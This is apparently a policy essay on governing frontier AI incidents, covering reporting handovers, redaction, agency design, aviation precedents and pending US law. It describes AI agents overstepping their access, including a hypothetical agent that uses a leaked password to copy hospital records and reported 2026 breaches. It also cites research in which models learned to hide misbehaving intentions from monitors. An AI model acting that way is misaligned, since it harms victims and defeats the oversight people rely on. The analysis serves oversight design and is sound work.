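Staff can also act before they understand the cause. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Some pauses will interrupt harmless work and waste computing time. But according to MeriTalk, the workshop's participants also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Waiting for certainty could therefore do much more harm than an unnecessary pause.

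### Dangerous details against outside scrutiny

Public reporting suffers most when a developer removes dangerous details, because its readers have no other way to check the conclusions. But requiring developers to publish everything would weaken confidential reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting and cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance, as a warning.

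The paper suggests several versions of each report. The public would receive the least detail, researchers who need to reproduce the failure would receive more, and a court could receive what its case required. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose that only governments receive details of how developers train and deploy models, while governments, other developers and independent experts all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. They admit that these categories of information overlap, since a technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable.

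Statistics are safer to publish than individual reports, but they can hide the most important cases. An authority can add small random errors to its totals so that readers cannot tell whether any particular report was counted. If it adds or subtracts up to three incidents in each category, a total of 60 remains useful, but a category with one incident may look empty, and that incident could be the first example of a new kind of failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* therefore recommends categories narrow enough to distinguish different failures, but broad enough that they don't identify a company and the random errors don't obscure the counts.

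Someone also has to check that the developer removed details for a good reason. The evaluator can do this if it sees both versions and can say publicly whether an omission affects its conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not tell which conclusions had lost part of their evidence.

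### One incident and six handovers

No country has yet joined the four mechanisms into one system. To see how they might fit together, suppose an agent in a training run at an American developer needs data it cannot download. It finds a leaked password, enters the booking system of a Canadian hospital and copies 2,000 appointment records. A monitor flags the activity nine days later. The "authority" in the table could be one body or several.

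| Handover | What the recipient gets | What the sender leaves out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice, from the developer to the hospital and the authority | Dates, systems entered, addresses the agent used and whether it has stopped | Theories about the cause, and the names of staff | The developer, within a legal deadline |
| Evidence, from the developer's systems to a protected store | Logs, the model and its earlier versions, the training environment and blocked actions | Logs of unrelated work | The law sets the list; the authority approves exceptions |
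| Independent inquiry, from the store to the investigators | The evidence, and interviews with staff | Patients' details and unrelated trade secrets | The authority chooses the investigators and the scope |
| Warning, from the authority to developers, software platforms and governments | The weakness, the signs of an attack and what to check | The developer's name and steps that an attacker could copy | The authority, after giving the developer a day to object |
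| Public summary, from the investigators to everyone | What happened, the likely cause and the planned repairs | Unfixed weaknesses and personal data | The investigators; the authority settles disputes over redactions |
| Check on repairs, from the developer to a second team | The changes, a copy of the repaired system and the original evidence | Unrelated systems | The second team reports, and the authority closes the case |

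The first notice can fail because it reaches the wrong person, for example if it is emailed to a hospital's public mailbox. The developer could also spend a week confirming the breach before telling anyone, while the leaked password still works. The deadline should therefore start when the developer's staff have good reason to suspect that an agent entered the hospital's system. In the notice, the developer should also ask the hospital to preserve its logs, because investigators will later need them to check the developer's account of the breach.

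Preserving evidence is hard because the model is still in training and changes every hour. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists intermediate versions of the model among the items that US agencies want developers to preserve, and advises companies to reconcile preservation rules with their privacy duties before an incident. Even with the right version, investigators may have to run it many times to reproduce the behaviour. If the agent looks for passwords in only 2% of attempts, ten reruns have an 18% chance of showing the behaviour, and 100 reruns have an 87% chance. The developer or the authority must therefore pay for enough computing as well as storage.

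The inquiry begins on the third day. Suppose investigators discover that another agent searched for passwords a month earlier, and that an engineer closed the alert. The developer's lawyers may want to limit interviews, because a court could use the earlier alert to show that the company was careless. If the developer controlled the inquiry, it could choose a period that began after the alert. The authority prevents this by setting the inquiry's scope, but it needs the legal power to demand older records. It could let the engineer explain her decision in confidence, while the hospital could still use the alert as evidence.

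The authority can send a warning before the investigators finish. On the fourth day, they know enough to tell others that agents are searching public websites for leaked passwords. Governments can compare warnings more easily if they use the same format. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects. Participants in NIST's workshop also called for common formats.

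The authority also has to decide who receives the warning. Kolt and colleagues would give safety information only to developers that contribute some. This rule gives companies a reason to take part, but it makes little sense for an urgent warning. In three of the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, the easiest place to stop the agents was outside the developer, at a software registry, a code-hosting site or the victim's own server. The authority should warn such organisations whether or not they have contributed information, and it can reserve the detailed analysis for companies that have.

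Receiving a warning can also create legal risk. Hoefer expects courts to use incident records to separate foreseeable failures from new ones, so a developer that ignored the warning could struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen its own agents stealing passwords. Most companies would respond to a warning by checking their systems, but some might choose not to join the channel. The authority could prevent this by requiring frontier developers to receive urgent warnings.

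The public summary follows a month later, and the developer asks the investigators to leave the earlier alert out of it on security grounds. The authority should reject this request, because the investigators could describe the alert without revealing how the monitor works. It should accept a request to withhold the name of a website that still exposes passwords, but set a date for publishing the name. If the final cause differs from the one in the first notice, the summary should explain the change. Otherwise readers may suspect a cover-up when the developer has only corrected an honest mistake.

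The last handover begins before the developer restarts the agents. The National Law Review reports that the US agencies recommend replaying an incident to verify that the new controls would have caught it, and recording any remaining risk. Passing this test shows that the developer has blocked the route the agent took to the hospital, but the agent may still look for passwords, so the second team should also give it unfamiliar tasks where other shortcuts are available.

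A repair can even make the next incident harder to notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which researchers penalised models for thinking openly about misbehaving. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave. If the developer trains its agent against the same monitor that caught it, the monitor may stop raising alarms only because the agent has learned to avoid it. The second team therefore needs a monitor that was not used in the training. The authority should send the results to everyone who received the warning, because some may have copied a repair that did not work.

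## One mechanism or several

The unnamed "authority" in the Canadian hospital example received the first notice, chose the investigators and sent out the warning. It could have been one agency or several. Arguments about this often confuse the question of which functions a government needs, such as receiving reports, testing models, investigating incidents and stopping a dangerous system, with the question of how many institutions should perform them. One agency could perform all four functions, while 50 US states could each set up an office that only received reports.

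*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions in comparing five American proposals, including one from OpenAI and one from civil society organisations. For each proposal, it examines who would govern and how. Most of the proposals rely on skilled staff and documented procedures, but they differ on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. Merging or splitting agencies would not resolve that difference.

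### What the main camps want

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers be required to publish their safety frameworks and system cards. It opposed detailed rules because testing methods were still changing. Singer and colleagues defend California's law, SB 53, on similar grounds. Officials who don't yet know which practices work can make companies disclose evidence, then use it to write better rules. This is a good argument when a government has few experts, because a bad rule can be hard to repeal. It is less persuasive now than it was in 2025, since the incidents of 2026 supplied some of the missing evidence. Singer and colleagues also say that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject, and that the government needs fuller reports of serious incidents. A company could publish everything the law requires and still release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

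Others think the essential mechanism is a compulsory audit, backed by the power to block a release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for registering and licensing frontier developers. The main reason to want such rules is that a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and holding back both removes that disadvantage. However, the auditor needs a standard to apply, and evaluators still cannot reliably tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests. A check before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

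A third camp wants one national regulator. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw licences from companies that broke the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. A national regulator could combine information that American officials held separately in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack, CAISSI had an agreement to test OpenAI's models, and several attorneys general were writing to OpenAI to ask what had happened.

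Some would go further and create one international agency. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all founders of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the most capable systems would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect developers, require audits and restrict dangerous work. The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, since AI agents run by American companies entered an Australian government portal and filled a German wiki with messages. A government may also act more slowly when its own companies harm foreigners. But an agency would need the consent of the United States and China, which have not yet published a definition of the incidents they will warn each other about. A model's weights would also be harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can count, because a thief can copy the weights onto a few storage drives.

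Brundage favours one main rule-maker and many enforcers. He wants Congress to set fines for breaking specific safety standards, which he thinks would be better than a patchwork of state laws. He also wants insurers, investors and corporate customers to demand good safety practices, so that a company that captured one of them would still have to satisfy the others. This combination is reasonable because the number of rule-makers and the number of enforcers are separate choices.

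Several independent examiners are more likely than one to notice a danger, but if each can block a release, they are also more likely to stop a safe model. If five bodies each wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 23%. This suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a country can let many bodies look for danger but give only one or two the power to block a model.

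### The power to stop a developer

Some critics think that none of the four mechanisms matters unless somebody can make a developer stop. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. She also argues that a system does not count as a safety system if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

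The Hugging Face breach supports these critics only in part. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had enough information to stop the test but let it continue. An official with the same information and the power to intervene might have stopped it, but no government had that information. A government that ordered a shutdown on the day OpenAI announced its role would have acted eight days after the attack ended. The power to stop a developer is therefore useful only if an official learns of the danger in time, through a report, an evaluator or a warning.

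Two bills before Congress would create such a power, but neither would clearly have covered this case. Broadband Breakfast points out that Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and one of the two models was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act, described below, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even internal use of a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. A more useful power for this kind of incident would let an official pause one test for a few days after agents escaped from it. This would disrupt the developer's work much less than a ban on the model, so officials could act on weaker evidence.

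The US government has already stopped a developer without such a law, through its 19-day export-control order against Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional that officials who have no safety standard will say no whenever a company asks to release a model. He compares AI developers to cryptocurrency companies, many of which came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. OpenAI would benefit from faster approvals, but his criticism is sound. Officials who order a developer to stop should specify what it has to fix before it can start again.

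The power to stop a model also makes confidential reporting harder. A suspension could cost a developer far more than a fine, so developers may hesitate to admit near misses to an official who can suspend their models. This is a reason to have different bodies receive reports and order suspensions, but a country may still need both functions.

### Arguments for and against a central body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice at the international level in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing lessons from earlier agreements on trade, the environment and security. They concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could work well, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than having many separate bodies.

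Robert Keohane and David Victor studied a similar problem in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely connected set of agreements and institutions with no single body in charge. They argued that it can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty when governments have different interests and do not know which policies will work, though it can also become incoherent. Both conditions hold for AI governance. Most of the arguments in these papers also apply to agencies within one country.

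**Authority.** A central body can impose conditions that its members could not impose alone. The EU's AI Office can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars on behalf of 27 countries, and few developers would give up the whole European market to avoid its rules. But a body with more members may have to accept weaker duties. Cihon and colleagues call this a dilemma between breadth and depth. For example, the US–China alert channel includes the two most important countries but has almost no public rules. The international network of testing bodies has published detailed methods, but China is not a member.

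Separate bodies duplicate work for companies and officials. From January 2027, a developer whose model escapes its control and kills someone could have to report to the EU, California and New York, each with a different deadline. The developer could also report voluntarily to CAISSI and the National Security Agency. A common form would eliminate most of this duplication without merging the bodies that receive the reports.

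The tech trade group CCIA puts the cost of separate rules much higher. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of the few laws on frontier safety, which apply to a handful of very rich companies.

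**Speed.** Central bodies tend to make rules slowly because many parties have to agree. The first round of world trade talks under the 1947 trade agreement involved 23 countries and took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986 involved 123 and took more than seven years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a treaty on testing could be out of date before countries ratified it. But during an incident, one central contact point can be faster. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox to tell Australia about its breach, and a single well-known emergency contact would clearly have been better.

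Relying on one body for everything is brittle because its failure affects every function at once. When the White House told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments, the British institute continued to publish its own work, so some government research on frontier models was still coming out. If a single international agency had replaced both bodies, one political decision might have stopped it from publishing.

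**Capture.** If there is one central regulator, a company has to influence only that body, but several smaller bodies can also be captured if they all face the same pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker. The letter called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The bill may have had other opponents, but federal pressure can matter even when no federal law overrides the state.

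**Forum shopping.** Companies and governments can look for the institution that suits them best. Meta did this when it stayed out of the EU's Code of Practice, and a developer does it by picking a lenient auditor. But forum shopping can also help people whom one institution has ignored. The researchers who found the German wiki took their evidence to Reuters, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. If they had been required to send it to a single regulator, a slow one could have delayed the news for months.

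On balance, these cases favour one set of definitions and a few well-known places to report, with several bodies able to test and investigate. They give much less support to a single agency that does everything, mainly because CAISSI's experience shows how quickly an agency can lose its ability to speak freely. This judgement would change if governments could protect an agency from political interference for a decade or more, but none has yet done so for AI.

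### How aviation divides the work

American aviation divides these functions on purpose. The FAA writes the rules, licenses pilots and can ground aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and NASA runs the confidential reporting system.

The NTSB began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator, which is harder for someone who works for it. The NTSB's report on the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, for example, listed the FAA's own conduct among the contributing causes, because the agency had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms and had not resolved the confusion.

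The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply formally to each one within 90 days and explain any refusal. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which lets the board discuss causes more freely. People who sue can still use the facts that its investigators collected.

This division has drawbacks. The bodies can disagree, and the regulator can reject good advice. Nor does the division make the regulator independent of industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States acted the day after that. Passengers benefited from having several regulators, because others acted before the one closest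 to the manufacturer did.

Under a similar division for AI, a regulator would keep the power to stop a model, and a separate body with the legal power to demand logs would investigate incidents. A confidential recipient would collect reports of near misses. If OpenAI's staff had told the regulator in May 2026 about the agents' messages in the package store, and the regulator had done nothing, it would have had a reason to leave that warning out of its report on the July breach. An independent investigator could have included it.

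Three full agencies might compete for the same few AI experts. A small investigative body could borrow specialists for each case, as long as they disclosed their ties to the developer. A government could also start with one or two permanent investigators, because few incidents are likely to need a full inquiry at first.

### The EU, California and the US government

The table compares what each government can do now, whether or not it has used the power.

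| Function | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | AI Office, by law | Office of Emergency Services, by law | CAISSI and the NSA, voluntarily |
| Collect near misses | Only with a related serious incident | No duty | CAISSI and the NSA, voluntarily |
| Examine models | AI Office can demand access | No state testing body | CAISSI, by agreement |
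| Investigate incidents | AI Office, but with no duty to investigate each one | Attorney general, for breaches of the law | No specialised investigator |
| Publish findings | No duty to publish incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | CAISSI stopped publishing assessments in June |
| Punish a developer | AI Office | Attorney general, through the courts | No specific penalty |
| Stop a model | AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall it | No power under SB 53 | Export-control order, with no published standard |

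#### One office in Brussels

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office can ask a developer for documents and other information. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API, or even to the source code. It can also investigate a wider danger after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

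If the office finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading information. Before using some of these powers, the office may hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the office could not have used them during the July attack. Like the AI Act's reporting duties, they may not cover internal prototypes. The office also receives reports from the developers it punishes, as the FAA did when pilots avoided its first reporting programme. Developers must report serious incidents under the Act, but the office will probably hear about few of the near misses they can lawfully keep to themselves.

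The EU therefore lacks a confidential channel for near misses and an investigator separate from the enforcer. It could add both without creating a large agency. For example, the Commission could pay a university or a national testing body to receive near-miss reports and share the lessons without naming the companies.

#### Separate parts in California

California separates the office that receives incident reports from the attorney general, who enforces the law. But the office can pass reports to the attorney general, so a developer's lawyers will probably treat a report to the office as a report to both. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, which is useful when the technology changes quickly.

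California's main gap is independent examination. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that, of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires outside audits. California officials can read a developer's description of its outside evaluators, but they have no testing body of their own to check that description.

#### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

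The US government has more technical knowledge than California and potentially more power than the EU, because most frontier developers are American. But it normally relies on guidance, agreements and invitations to report. Its strongest action, the 19-day shutdown, used a trade law that Congress did not write for AI safety. The government therefore has almost no options between asking a company to cooperate and shutting down its model.

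Duplication is also a problem. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Illinois will separately require large developers to have their safety frameworks audited. One auditor could probably do most of this work in a single visit and send the relevant findings to each authority.

### The Great American AI Act and state law

Congress has considered replacing these arrangements with a national system. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It also included outside audits and whistleblower protections.

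The freeze divided people who otherwise wanted a federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

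On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its official summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes duties that grow with a developer's size:

- **All frontier developers** would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it.
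- **Very large developers**, which have spent at least $10 billion, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their risks continuously.

Revenue thresholds also apply to the two higher groups. The verifier could access unredacted material at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The developer could challenge the order at an administrative hearing and then in court.

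The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses some of the weaknesses of private auditing. Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give it a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire. The bill also defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk as one outweighed by the model's benefits, so verifiers would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of mass deaths.

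The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach as a reportable incident. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a model and, unlike California's, does not require death or injury. The bill does not define the phrase, so OpenAI could have argued that agents it was able to switch off were still under its control. The bill's penalties are also higher than California's. The maximum is $1 million for each day a report is late, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

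#### The status of the override

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state frontier AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. In November Trahan was still revising the bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

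As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the official summary says the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal penalties. The bill would therefore centralise the rules while allowing many enforcers, much as Brundage recommends.

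Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. The federal bill would override state laws with weaker protections than its own and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

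Under a federal minimum, someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York's law will give developers only 72 hours to report, but it covers a narrow range of incidents. If the federal law covered more incidents and allowed more time, each would be stricter in one respect. Congress could solve this by comparing individual duties, so that New York's deadline still applied to incidents that both laws covered. Companies would still face different deadlines, which industry groups want to avoid. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, says the real question is whether companies have a harmonised national approach.

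Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate from January. Most bills there need 60 votes to overcome opposition, so Democrats will need some Republican votes, and President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

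The administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. States may therefore weaken their laws even if the administration's legal theory is wrong.

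### A first step for a state with little money

A US state or small country that cannot afford all four mechanisms should probably start by requiring incident notices. A model can write malicious software about as well in Kenya as in Britain, so Kenya can use British test results when Britain publishes them. But if an AI agent enters a Kenyan hospital's computers, the developer or the hospital may be the only one who knows, and no foreign test will reveal it.

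The law could be short. A developer with good reason to suspect that its agent had entered a non-public system in that state would have to tell the victim and a named government office. It would also have to keep the relevant logs. If it had already written a report for the EU or California, it could submit a copy. The office would also accept reports from victims and outside researchers, because developers often fail to notice incidents.

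Developers would bear most of the cost. An office of three people, at a total cost of $200,000 each, would need $600,000 a year, or 6% of CAISSI's budget. These staffing figures are invented, but a testing laboratory would clearly cost far more. The state could also use an existing body. Utah's failed bill, for example, would have sent reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

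A small state may struggle to punish a large foreign company. It could require companies that sell AI to its government to report serious incidents promptly, or agree with other states to exclude any company that hides one from any of them. Several states could later share a confidential channel for near misses, so that each does not need its own expensive analysts to read the same few reports.

Public reporting would be almost as easy to require, but California already makes the main developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, and anyone in the world can read them. If a federal law overrode California's without imposing an equivalent duty, other states and countries would have to demand these documents themselves.
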